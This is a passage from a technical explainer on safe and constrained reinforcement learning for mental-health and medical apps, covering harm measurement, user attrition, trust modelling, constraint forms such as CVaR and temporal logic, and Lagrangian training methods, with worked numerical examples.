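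Experts in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* agreed that short-term deterioration can be part of therapy, but said it could amount to an adverse reaction if, for example, it makes the person drop out. *Deterioration in mental health* reports that many therapists regard worsening as a natural part of treatment, but few of the patients interviewed for the study did. A constraint can allow for planned discomfort if a clinician and the user agree beforehand which exercises may cause it and how long it should last. Distress outside those terms would still count under the constraint.

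The opposite mistake is to treat a pleasant conversation as a benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of chatbots, some of which sought a relationship with the user. Those chatbots improved people's mood at first, but the effect faded with repeated conversations and did not lead to better psychosocial health. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect on loneliness or social health over three weeks, compared with playing word games. Neither result shows that the chatbots did harm. But a reply that goes along with a delusion, or helps an anxious person avoid what they fear, may be welcome at the time and harmful later. Jafari and colleagues include both risks in their test.

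Short-term gains sometimes last. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), distress had fallen more after a month among people who had one session with a chatbot than in a control group (9.8 points against 7.3), though the gap was smaller than after a week. Students who used a wellbeing app in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reported more positive feelings than a control group after four and six weeks. Because mood after a session predicts later wellbeing in some products and not in others, developers need to measure both. They can use daily reports to time prompts, and check for lasting harm by giving users and a comparison group a questionnaire every few weeks.

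### Unequal errors and the loss of privacy

A detector's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the invented detector catches 80% of distressed days among speakers of one language and 60% among speakers of another, with the same false-alarm rate. The app logs a cost of 3 units for both groups, but the true cost is 3.2 for the first and 4.2 for the second.

Such differences are common. Akre-Bhide and colleagues' sensor models did worse for women on seven of nine questions about mood, even though about two-thirds of the participants were women. A review of 25 studies of depression and speech, cited by Wiley and colleagues, found that accuracy varied with language, among other factors. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports accuracy comparable to the PHQ-9 in Brazilian Portuguese, but it acknowledges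 that its sample had limited diversity, and the result is weak evidence of accuracy in other languages. Cultural assumptions also affect human raters. Jafari and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement among their psychiatrists to a culturally informed approach that not all of them took. A developer therefore has to check the detector's sensitivity in each language, at the threshold the app will use, and validate each translated questionnaire even if the original was validated.

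Collecting more data might improve accuracy, but it would reduce privacy. The sensor study recorded heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen, movement, surrounding noise, and when people slept and woke, yet its models reached an AUROC of only 0.573. One of the most useful inputs was Apple's estimate of resting energy use, which differs between the sexes, so the models may have partly been inferring the user's sex. But less intrusive methods do not necessarily work. Wiley and colleagues also trained a model on neighbourhood data and the sound of the voice, without transcribing any words, and it scored 0.494.

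Checking for missed cases also intrudes on the privacy of people the detector correctly did not flag. The clinicians in the Ash study had to read 594 conversations with no signs of risk to find six that had them. A daily question collects much less information, and people know when they are answering it. They can also decline, which leaves a gap in the data.

### Silence and departure

A missing answer may mean that someone is too unhappy to reply, or that they are fine and busy. In *Validation of a patient-based strategy for ambulatory monitoring of oncological pain*, 16 of the 20 patients who stopped using a cancer-pain app after more than 12 weeks had died in that period. But of 16 living patients contacted who had never really started using it, five said their symptoms were under control and two said the app reminded them too much of their disease. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions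 for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, when the people who designed and tried out a stress-management chatbot didn't reply to it, this was often because it had become one demand too many.

Larger studies also give mixed results on whether distressed people respond less. Among the Spanish students, those who had attempted suicide in the previous year had about a quarter of the odds of taking part, and those who had recently experienced sexual assault answered about 20% fewer prompts than other students. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* found that earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict missed prompts among outpatients. In *A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?*, a study of adolescent girls, those who usually felt *less* negative emotion were more likely to miss a later questionnaire. Developers cannot settle the question from their own records.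 Observed data alone cannot show whether an answer is missing because of what it would have been, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*.

Something recorded later can sometimes stand in for the missing answer. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the person's next state for this purpose. Their method is for missing rewards, but it applies equally to a missing cost. Suppose that, on days when users answer, a distressed day leads to few steps the next morning 80% of the time and a calm day does so 30% of the time. The developer looks for two values, x for a morning with few steps and y for any other morning, that average 1 after a distressed day and 0 after a calm one:

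0.8x + 0.2y = 1 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.

The solution is x = 1.4 and y = −0.6. If few steps follow 7 out of 10 unanswered days, the estimate is 7 × 1.4 − 3 × 0.6 = 8 distressed days. Neither value could be the probability of distress on a single day, but the total is right on average. The method assumes that distress and steps are linked in the same way on unanswered days as on answered ones. It also requires the phone to keep recording steps, so it can't be used after someone deletes the app.

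The invented app also needs a rule for skipped questions. Wei and colleagues let the policy depend on whether the last result is missing, just as a clinician might choose a more cautious treatment without a recent laboratory test. In the app, the cautious choice is to send no prompt and to count any prompt already sent that day as sent during distress.

Users leaving is a bigger problem because it can make an app look safer. Suppose that, of 100 users, 80 have 3 distressed days a month and 20 have 18, which gives the usual average of 6. The app prompts everyone every day, so the average cost is 6 units. Then the 20 unhappiest users delete it. The average cost among the other 80 is 3 units, so the app now meets its limit even though it makes the same decisions as before. It also earns 33 points of engagement per remaining user, compared with the 30 it would have earned by keeping everyone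 and prompting on half of distressed days. Training that maximises the average over current users would therefore favour driving the unhappy ones away. If the developers instead total the points over everyone who started, keeping everyone earns more, with 3,000 points compared with 2,640.

The same mechanism appears in other kinds of machine learning. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulates a classifier used by two groups of equal size. People leave more often when it misclassifies them more often, and each new version is trained on data from those who remain. After 500 rounds, one group has almost vanished from the data. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models a person who ends the interaction as a hidden cost builds up, after which the program receives no reward. Training therefore favors keeping people, but only if the objective includes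 the rewards lost when they leave.

Many users also leave. *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App* cites a review in which the median mental-health app retained 3.9% of its users after 15 days. Of the 3,237 people who answered the first time in *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App*, 787 answered again, and average depression and anxiety scores fell among those 787. Keeping leavers in the denominator doesn't solve the problem, because they receive no more prompts and so add no cost. In the example, the average would fall to 2.4 units. Wang and colleagues also warn against assigning missing results an arbitrary penalty, because the size of the penalty can determine the estimate. A better approach is to limit departures separately, by comparing how many previously distressed users leave with how many leave in a comparison group, and to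 ask a sample of leavers why they left.

### Trust as something the system changes

Trust affects whether users stay with a programme and whether they follow its advice. In *Determinants of Dropout From a Virtual Agent–Based App for Insomnia Management*, only 551 of 9,657 users completed the programme. More depressed users were more likely to leave early, while those who found the app's virtual agent benevolent and credible were less likely to. Since the app's behaviour can change those beliefs, a model of its effects needs to include trust as part of the state.

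Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues built such a model in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (September 2026). Their system decides, perhaps once an hour, whether to advise a construction worker to take a break. The state consists of the worker's health and trust. *Health loss* is how far health has fallen below a healthy baseline, and trust is the probability that the worker follows a recommendation. In the main simulations, health loss is multiplied by 0.7 if the worker takes the advice and by 1.2 otherwise.

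Trust then rises or falls by a fixed step, depending on whether the advice seems to have been needed. If health loss ends at or above a personal threshold, advice raises trust and silence lowers it. If it ends below the threshold, the effects reverse. For a worker with a threshold of 0.2, a trust step of 0.1, a current health loss of 0.2 and trust of 0.5, the equations give these results:

| What happens | Health loss afterwards | Trust afterwards |
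|---|---|---|
| Advice, followed | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Advice, ignored | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| No advice | 0.24 | 0.4 |

The worker who rests and recovers trusts the system less, while the one who ignores the advice and gets worse trusts it more. This is an odd general rule, and the paper includes no data from workers to support it, though people may sometimes reason this way because a warning that works can look unnecessary afterwards.

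The system's objective is to minimise health loss and lost working time, weighted equally. In the example, a break reduces the health part of the next hour's total by 0.05 but adds 0.1 for lost work, so most of its value comes later. Mollabagher and colleagues compared a policy that plans two steps ahead with long-horizon policies trained by reinforcement learning over 30-step episodes, separately for each of 121 types of worker. Starting from the state in the example, the two-step policy gave no advice to workers with a low threshold or a small trust step. The long-horizon policies generally advised these workers early and often, and were more cautious with workers who had high values for both.

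The long-horizon policies did better for most types of worker, though the two-step policy was competitive and sometimes better. For the worker in the example, the two-step policy gave no advice until trust and health had fallen. The long-horizon policy advised from the start, and both trust and health improved. When the trust step was 0.2, the long-horizon policy did worse than the two-step policy at first and overtook it later. The overall advantage persisted with two other random seeds and three other starting states. These were all simulations in which the system had access to each worker's exact level of trust. The results show that planning ahead can improve outcomes, provided trust works as the equations assume. The researchers plan to test the simulator with real workers.

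In the same equations, trust can rise while health declines, so high trust doesn't mean the system deserves it. If the same worker starts with a health loss of 0.1 and trust of 0.2, and the system says nothing for three hours, trust rises to 0.5 because the health loss, though it grows to 0.17, is still below the worker's threshold. Similarly, in one of the simulations, the two-step policy at first gained trust by staying silent as health deteriorated.

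Maximising trust is not a safety constraint, because it sets no limit on harm and rewards anything that makes people more trusting, including flattery and hiding mistakes. Matching the level of trust to the system's record is not enough either. Suppose that 7 of an app's 10 suggestions are sound. A user who follows 7 at random trusts the app exactly as often as it is right, but on average follows 2.1 unsound suggestions and ignores 2.1 sound ones. Deserved trust means following the sound suggestions and rejecting the others, which people can do only if the app gives its reasons and shows how uncertain it is. A constraint could limit how often users follow advice that a clinician, reviewing a sample later, judges unsafe, so that what counts as harm does not depend on how much users trust the app.

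## Choosing the mathematical form of a constraint

Even with a perfect measure of harm, "no more than 3 units in 30 days" is ambiguous. It could apply to the average user, to nearly every user or to every user, and the 30 days could be a calendar month or any 30 days in a row. Each reading has its own formula, and a policy that satisfies one can badly violate another.

### The standard model and the solution of the example

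A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has these parts:

- S, the set of states, such as calm and distressed
- A, the set of actions, such as prompting and staying silent
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next if the program takes action a in state s
- r(s, a) and c(s, a), the reward and the cost of taking action a in state s
- γ, the discount factor
- d, the limit on cost.

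A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

maximise E_π[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E_π[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

E_π is the average over everything that may happen when the program follows π, and Σ sums over the decisions t = 0, 1, 2, …. If there are several harms, each has its own cost and limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters, such as recent prompting, has to be part of the state.

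When the states are few and P is known, a linear program gives the exact answer. Its unknowns are how often the program takes each action in each state. In the small invented example, let p be the share of calm days with a prompt and q the share of distressed days with one. Over 30 days, without discounting, the problem is to

maximise 24p + 12q subject to 6q ≤ 3, with p and q between 0 and 1.

Prompts on calm days earn points and have zero cost, so p = 1. Prompts on distressed days also earn points, so q should be as high as the limit allows, which is 1/2. The best policy prompts on every calm day and half of the distressed days, earning 24 + 6 = 30 points at a cost of 3 units.

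In the discounted version, Kushwaha and colleagues scale the frequencies by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, but they don't scale d. As written, their linear program would permit 20 times the intended cost at γ = 0.95.

A policy that does the same thing on every distressed day uses either 6 units or none. Only using none is allowed, and it earns 24 points. Randomising on distressed days earns the other 6 points. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on long-run average costs, the best policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. With one limit, the policy therefore needs to randomise only on distressed days. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted totals. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*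 suggests that randomising may also help keep people engaged in behavioural apps, by occasionally sending a prompt when a fixed rule would send none.

### What the average hides

Suppose that every day has a 20% chance of being distressed, whatever happened the day before. Under the best policy, each day then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of bringing a prompt on a distressed day. The number N of such prompts that one user gets in 30 days follows a binomial distribution with 30 trials and probability 0.1:

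P(N = k) = (30 choose k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9³⁰⁻ᵏ.

The constraint is met because it limits only the average, which is 3. But about 35% of users receive more than 3 of these prompts, and about 7% receive 6 or more, at least twice the limit.

These users differ only by chance. The gap is wider in the earlier population of 100 users, where 80 had 3 distressed days a month and 20 had 18. If the system prompts on half of the distressed days, each user in the first group accumulates 1.5 units and each user in the second accumulates 9, and the average is again exactly 3.

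### Limits that protect individuals

Let C be one user's total cost over the period. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that it exceeds the limit:

P(C > d) ≤ δ.

With d = 3 and δ = 0.05, at most 5% of users may have more than 3 units. In medicine, the event is often that a patient's condition becomes dangerous at any point in treatment. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, require

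P(xₜ is safe for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − α,

where xₜ is the patient's condition at time t and T is the end of treatment. This covers the hours between clinical contacts, which a check at each contact would miss. Their method applies a stricter standard at each contact, so that the patient is unlikely to leave the safe region before the next one.

Some chance constraints fit the standard model. If the cost is 1 when a patient first enters a failure state, such as a critical emergency, and 0 otherwise, then the expected total undiscounted cost is the probability of failure. For harms that can recur, many methods instead rely on an inequality. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps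 therefore also limits the probability, but the two constraints are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

The substitute can lose points by being stricter than necessary. By the same kind of argument, the probability of 4 or more units is at most a quarter of the average cost. To guarantee a probability of at most 5% using this bound, the app would have to keep its average cost at or below 0.2 units, which yields 24.4 points. If the limit is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, the average cost can be as high as 1.4 units, which yields 26.8 points.

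A chance constraint also treats a user with 4 units and a user with 15 as equally bad. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes the size of the excess into account by averaging the worst cases. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it for the worst fraction α as

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of cases does not exceed. With 100 users and α = 0.1, this means sorting the users by cost and averaging the ten highest. In their illustration, 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The mean is 10, well within a limit of 25, but the CVaR is 100.

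Tetteh and Fleming also measured this tail in simulated robots trained by five standard methods on three navigation tasks, all with a limit of 25 on mean cost. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies exceeded the limit on mean cost too. The method that met it on one task had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On the navigation tasks where stricter constraints were tried, including some aimed at the tail, the robots became almost useless before the tail came within the limit. But on two simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the tail and kept performance high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works where a policy can reliably be both safe and successful in the same episode. If that carries over to health apps, a CVaR limit is practical only if the app can do most of its good without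 the risky action. The invented app can, since 24 of its possible 36 points come from calm days.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can be part of the objective instead of a constraint. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) uses it this way for a simulated two-drug HIV treatment, and improves both the average result and the worst tenth of results.

The strictest version allows no exceptions:

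P(C ≤ d) = 1.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show that a policy which sees only the current state can't make good use of such a limit. If it ever prompts on distressed days, some unlucky user will eventually go over. The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state:

Kₜ = d − (cost so far).

In the app, combining the two states "calm" and "distressed" with the number of units left (3, 2, 1 or 0) gives eight states. The policy can then prompt on a user's first three distressed days and on no distressed days after that. The next table compares it with policies that prompt with a fixed probability on every distressed day. All the policies prompt on every calm day.

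| Limit | Distressed days with a prompt | Points | Average cost | Users above 3 units | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3 | Half, at random | 30.0 | 3.0 | 35% | 6.1 |
| At most 5% of users above 3 | 23%, at random | 26.8 | 1.4 | 5% | 3.6 |
| Worst tenth averages at most 3 | One in six, at random | 26.0 | 1.0 | 2% | 3.0 |
| No user above 3 | The first three | 29.9 | 2.9 | None | 3.0 |
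| No prompt on a distressed day | None | 24.0 | 0 | None | 0 |

If the app keeps count of harms, protecting every user loses a tenth of a point compared with protecting only the average. Without a count, protecting even 95% of users loses more than 3 points. There is therefore little reason to constrain only the average for harms the app can count.

If one action commits the program to others, the count has to include those later actions. Castellano and colleagues allow an action only if the remaining budget covers the worst case that could follow, assuming the program makes the best choices later. A prompt needs 1 unit of budget because the app can always withhold the next one. A drug that patients must taper off slowly might need several units available before the first dose.

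A system can realistically guarantee only what it controls. For example, an app can guarantee that it sends no more than three prompts on days when it has flagged the user as distressed. But a user could become depressed under any policy, even one that sends no prompts, so constraints on outcomes like depression have to limit a probability, an average or the worst cases.

### Limits on steps, windows, groups and order

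Some harms need only one bad moment. A limit on every step requires

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every t.

Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy, where the dose at each session must stay below a maximum. The patient's condition can also need limits at each step. Sepsis researchers often reward a policy for improving the patient's SOFA score, which combines the functioning of several organs. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that a policy can improve this score and still take the patient through unsafe states. The paper therefore requires safety indicators to stay within limits at each decision.

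A milder form, which Wachi and colleagues include in their survey, limits the *average* cost at each step. In the app, limiting each day's average cost to 0.1 units permits the coin toss. It rules out prompting on every distressed day for 15 days and on none for the next 15, although that schedule also averages 3 units a month.

The counter that resets each month has a similar weakness. A user who is distressed on the last three days of one month and the first three of the next could receive six prompts in six days. A *rolling window* of w days closes the gap:

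cₜ₋w₊₁ + … + cₜ ≤ d for every day t.

With a window of w = 30 days and a limit of d = 3, no 30-day period can contain more than three such prompts. The program now has to store the date of each recent prompt as well as the number of prompts. Timing rules can also limit how long someone goes without contact. The treatment model of Wang, Kawano and colleagues sets a minimum and a maximum gap between clinical contacts, and a maximum number of contacts for the whole course of treatment.

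A *subgroup constraint* applies the limit to each group g separately:

E[C | group g] ≤ d for every g.

In the population of 80 and 20, the app could meet the constraint by prompting the first group on all 3 of their distressed days and the second group on 3 of their 18. Everyone then has 3 units of harm. Average engagement is 30 points, the same as if the app prompted everyone on half of their distressed days, because each unit of harm adds 2 points regardless of which user bears it. The unhappiest users are far better protected and the developer loses no engagement, but it has no reason to make this change unless the constraint requires it.

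Comparing groups still involves a choice of values. Equal harm here means very unequal treatment, with some people prompted on every distressed day and others on a sixth of them. Zhao notes that equalizing actions, benefits or health outcomes leads to different policies, and warns that a noisy finding of no difference between groups is not evidence that they fare equally.

Other requirements concern the order of events. *Temporal logic* is a notation for these. It adds operators such as G ("always") and W ("unless or until") to ordinary logic. For example,

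G(crisis → (no prompt W clinician contact))

means that after a message about immediate danger, the app sends no ordinary prompt until a clinician has made contact. If the contact never happens, prompts never resume. The more common operator U would also require the contact to take place, which an app cannot ensure by itself. Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which stage the events have reached, and the developer adds its stage to the program's state. This rule needs only one extra fact, whether the user is waiting for a clinician.

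Temporal logic can also require the app to act. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* (Johnson, Zawadzki and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a phone offers brief stress-management exercises when people report a stronger stress response than is usual for them. A developer could write a rule like this as "always, if such a report arrives, an exercise follows within ten minutes". The trial uses a week of each person's answers to establish what is usual, so the same report can trigger an exercise for one person but not another.

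### Discounting and late harm

Discounting suits rewards better than slow harms. Suppose the limit on dependence is 3 units, and a chatbot causes none for 90 days and then 0.1 units a day for the next 90. The total is 9 units, but a steep enough discount would bring the measured total under the limit.

| Daily discount factor γ | Cost that the constraint counts | Within the limit of 3? |
|---|---|---|
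| 1 (no discounting) | 9.0 units | No |
| 0.999 | 7.9 units | No |
| 0.99 | 2.4 units | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.02 units | Yes |

With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.95, harm in the second 90 days counts for about a hundredth as much as the same harm in the first 90. A developer who chose this factor to make learning from daily engagement more stable would have effectively removed user dependence from the constraint without changing the limit.

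The cost can have its own discount factor, separate from the reward's. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any policy meets the limits in such a problem, there is an optimal policy that may randomise and change over time at first, but follows a fixed, non-random rule from some step onwards. The drawback is that separate factors make training more complicated. Wachi and colleagues explain that when the two factors are equal, reward and cost combine into a single value, which makes the usual training methods simple.

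For dependence, it is usually simpler to limit one undiscounted measurement at the end of the period, such as the dependence score at 90 days, than a running total. The period must be long enough for the harm to appear, because a 30-day limit ignores everything after day 30, whatever the discount factor. Designers also need to specify whether a limit on a total applies to discounted or undiscounted costs. Tetteh and Fleming note that the methods they tested learn from discounted costs, but that they evaluated those methods by adding up undiscounted costs.

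### A recent method for capping an adverse event

Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, deal with a common medical case: one outcome to improve, one adverse event to limit, and records of past treatment instead of a randomised trial. Their method, PLUC, learns the probability π(X) of treating a patient with characteristics X. The constraint is

E[π(X) × Δν(X)] ≤ α,

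where Δν(X) is the amount by which treatment raises that patient's probability of the adverse event. The policy may therefore add at most α to the rate that would occur if nobody had treatment. The method assumes that treatment never lowers this risk for anyone.

PLUC divides the data into three parts. It uses two to estimate treatment effects and learn candidate policies, which differ in their penalty on the adverse event or in how they turn estimated benefit into a probability of treatment. A correction step reduces bias in the estimates. On the third part, PLUC calculates a 95% upper confidence bound on each candidate's added risk and discards any candidate whose bound is above the cap. From the remaining policies, it picks the one with the highest lower bound on benefit. If none remain, it recommends treating nobody.

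The researchers tested the method on simulated patients, with 50 repetitions at each of three sample sizes: 3,000, 6,000 and 18,000. The cap was 0.1, so in the main scenario, where 25% of untreated patients had the adverse event, a policy could raise the rate to 35% at most. They checked the learned policies on a million further simulated patients, whose outcomes with and without treatment were both known. They report that PLUC consistently respected the cap, but they show this in plots and do not count violations. A count would matter because the method compares 50 candidates without adjusting the confidence bounds for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely to accept a policy slightly above the cap.

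An older method, BR-O, failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in the main scenario and sometimes exceeded the cap. The comparison is not entirely fair, because BR-O was designed for randomised trials with smaller samples. It outperformed PLUC in a scenario where the adverse event was so rare that the cap made no difference.

PLUC caps the average added risk across patients, so a policy could satisfy it by treating one patient in five and raising the risk of each by 50 percentage points. The researchers also plot a stricter rule, which treats only patients who would benefit and whose own added risk is at most 0.1. This rule reliably meets the cap but achieves less benefit. PLUC covers only a single decision. If a treatment carried an independent 10% risk every month, 72% of patients would have the adverse event at least once within a year.

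### Matching the form to the harm

One system may need several forms of constraint. The larger invented app limits prompts over a rolling window, limits prompting during distress on average, and applies the crisis rule at every step. For distress, the counter would be better than an average, as long as the detector is accurate enough to make the count reliable.

| Kind of harm | Suitable form | Data it demands |
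|---|---|---|
| Minor annoyance, spread evenly | Average total | Costs for a representative sample, including people who left |
| Small harms that build up in one person | Cap for every user over a rolling window | A dated log for each user, available before each decision |
| Serious outcome that no policy can rule out, such as an emergency admission | Limit on its probability | Whether it happened to each patient, over the whole period |
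| A few people harmed very badly | CVaR | Complete totals for many users, since only the worst cases enter the estimate |
| One dangerous action, such as an overdose | Limit at every step | A reliable reading before each action, and a known safe range |
| Harm concentrated in one group | Subgroup limit | Group membership, and enough people in each group |
| A step left out or taken too early, such as a prompt straight after a crisis | Temporal logic | Reliable detection of each event, with its time |
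| Slow harm, such as dependence | Undiscounted limit on a later measurement | Months of follow-up, and a comparison group |

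## Training a policy within its constraints

The linear program used for the small invented app needs few states and known probabilities. Real systems have far more states and must learn from trial and error, stored records or people's ratings. Most training methods for these systems turn the limit on harm into a penalty and adjust its size during training.

### The multiplier as a price

Let J_r(π) be the expected reward of a policy π over the period, and J_c(π) its expected cost, which must not exceed d. The Lagrangian method, as Kushwaha and colleagues set it out, combines the two in one expression:

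L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. A policy loses λ points for each unit over the limit and gains λ points for each unit under it. Since λd is the same for every policy, finding the best policy at a fixed λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, and standard algorithms apply.

That leaves the choice of λ. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at that price. For a policy within the limit, L is at least as large as its reward, so g(λ) can't be lower than the best reward possible within the limit. The developer therefore looks for the λ that makes g as small as possible. If policies may randomise and at least one stays strictly below the limit, the smallest g equals the best reward within the limit. The slope of g is d − J_c(π), where π is the best policy at the current price, so moving downhill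 in steps of size α gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)).

In the small example, with p and q again the shares of calm and distressed days with a prompt, the expression becomes

24p + 12q − λ(6q − 3) = 24p + 6(2 − λ)q + 3λ.

As with a fixed penalty, the best policy prompts on every distressed day when λ is below 2 and on none when λ is above 2. So g(λ) is 36 − 3λ up to λ = 2 and 24 + 3λ after that. Its minimum, at λ = 2, is 30 points, the same as the linear program's result.

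The value 2 is the engagement gained per extra unit of cost allowed. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call this a shadow price for harmfulness.

### A run that never settles

Suppose training starts at λ = 0 with a step size of α = 0.1. In each round, the program finds the best policy for the current λ, measures that policy's cost and updates λ.

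| Round | Price λ | Value of a prompt on a distressed day (2 − λ) | Distressed days with a prompt | Cost | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | All | 6 units | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | All | 6 units | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0.2 | All | 6 units | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.1 | −0.1 | None | 0 units | 1.8 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | All | 6 units | 2.1 |

From round 7 on, the policy alternates each round between prompting on all distressed days and on none. The average cost over any two successive rounds is 3 units, exactly the limit. But the developer releases only one policy, normally the last one saved, and its cost is either 6 units or 0. A developer could therefore truthfully say that the later rounds met the limit on average, yet release a policy whose cost is twice the limit.

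A smaller step size does not fix this. With α = 0.01, the penalty weight swings by 0.03 instead of 0.3, but the best policy at any weight other than 2 is still all or nothing.

Here the developer could keep both policies and have the app toss a coin between them on each distressed day. If the app tossed the coin once per user instead, the average would still be 3 units, but half the users would each bear 6 units and the other half none. Mixing is much less practical for a large neural network, because the developer would have to store and run several versions of it. Averaging their parameters into one network does not average their behaviour.

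Many language-model methods make the policy respond more gradually by charging it for departing from a reference policy. Suppose the reference prompts on half of distressed days, and the charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The best share is then

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2 − λ)/β)).

With β = 0.5, q is 60% at λ = 1.8 and 45% at λ = 2.1, and the updates settle at λ = 2 and q = 50%. With β = 0.05, q drops to 12% at λ = 2.1, and the updates keep oscillating. Chittepu and colleagues prove more generally that the average cost falls smoothly as λ rises, and that it falls more steeply when β is smaller.

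### Making the last policy meet the limit

Instability is a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some remedies come from control engineering. The basic update adds up past excesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, which reduces overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances that affect the cost, but its evidence comes only from simulated environments. Better control of the multiplier would not fix the worked run, because no multiplier value makes prompting on half of distressed days the single best choice.

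Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change the penalty instead. Their method for language models keeps a fixed weight λ but charges only for the excess:

maximise J_r(π) − λ max(J_c(π) − d, 0).

In the small example, any weight above 2 now gives the right answer. With λ = 3, prompting on all distressed days scores 12 − 9 = 3, prompting on none scores 0, and prompting on half scores 6 with no penalty. A fixed penalty on every unit of cost could not give this answer because it also applied below the limit.

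By their theorem, if rewards never exceed R_max in size and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy for the penalised problem exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best policy within the limit. The proof also assumes that the best compliant policy has a non-negative reward. The main assumption is that training finds the best policy, which nobody can check for a large network. The bound is loose. In the small example, where R_max = 36 points, the theorem requires a weight of 360 to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 units, although any weight above 2 is enough. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose the weight by experiment rather than from R_max. At a weight of 30, all the replies they tested scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

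Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooth the corner at the limit, which gives the program a small reward for staying below it and a growing penalty as it goes over. They state that a weight at or above the best multiplier recovers the constrained solution. This holds only approximately in the small example, where the policy settles at about 2.6 units and gives up 0.8 points with a weight of 3 and a smoothing parameter of 1. A developer who distrusts the cost estimates might welcome this margin below the limit.

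Optimistic primal-dual updates keep the changing multiplier but correct for its delay. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) presents a method that first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to make the actual update. In the paper's experiments, the multiplier moves by twice the current excess minus the previous excess. If the excess has fallen from 3 units to 1, this gives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the multiplier starts to fall before the policy has dropped below the limit. The method also restricts how far the policy can move in each round, because prediction alone could not help a policy that jumps between extremes.

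Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges at a geometric rate to the best policy that meets the constraints. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every constraint with some margin, that rewards are bounded, that the reference policy gives every possible reply some probability, and that updates are exact. For neural networks, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

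They demonstrate the difference on a problem much like the invented app, with a single state and two actions. One action earns 1 point, but the policy may choose it at most 30% of the time. The ordinary updates kept swinging, while the optimistic ones settled. The same happened when they trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, but they deliberately chose steps large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. That experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method tolerates bad settings better, but not how much it would improve on a well-tuned alternative.

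### Constrained Policy Optimization

An older approach avoids the swings by keeping each step small. Achiam and colleagues published *Constrained Policy Optimization* in 2017. Each update solves a small constrained problem around the current policy π_k:

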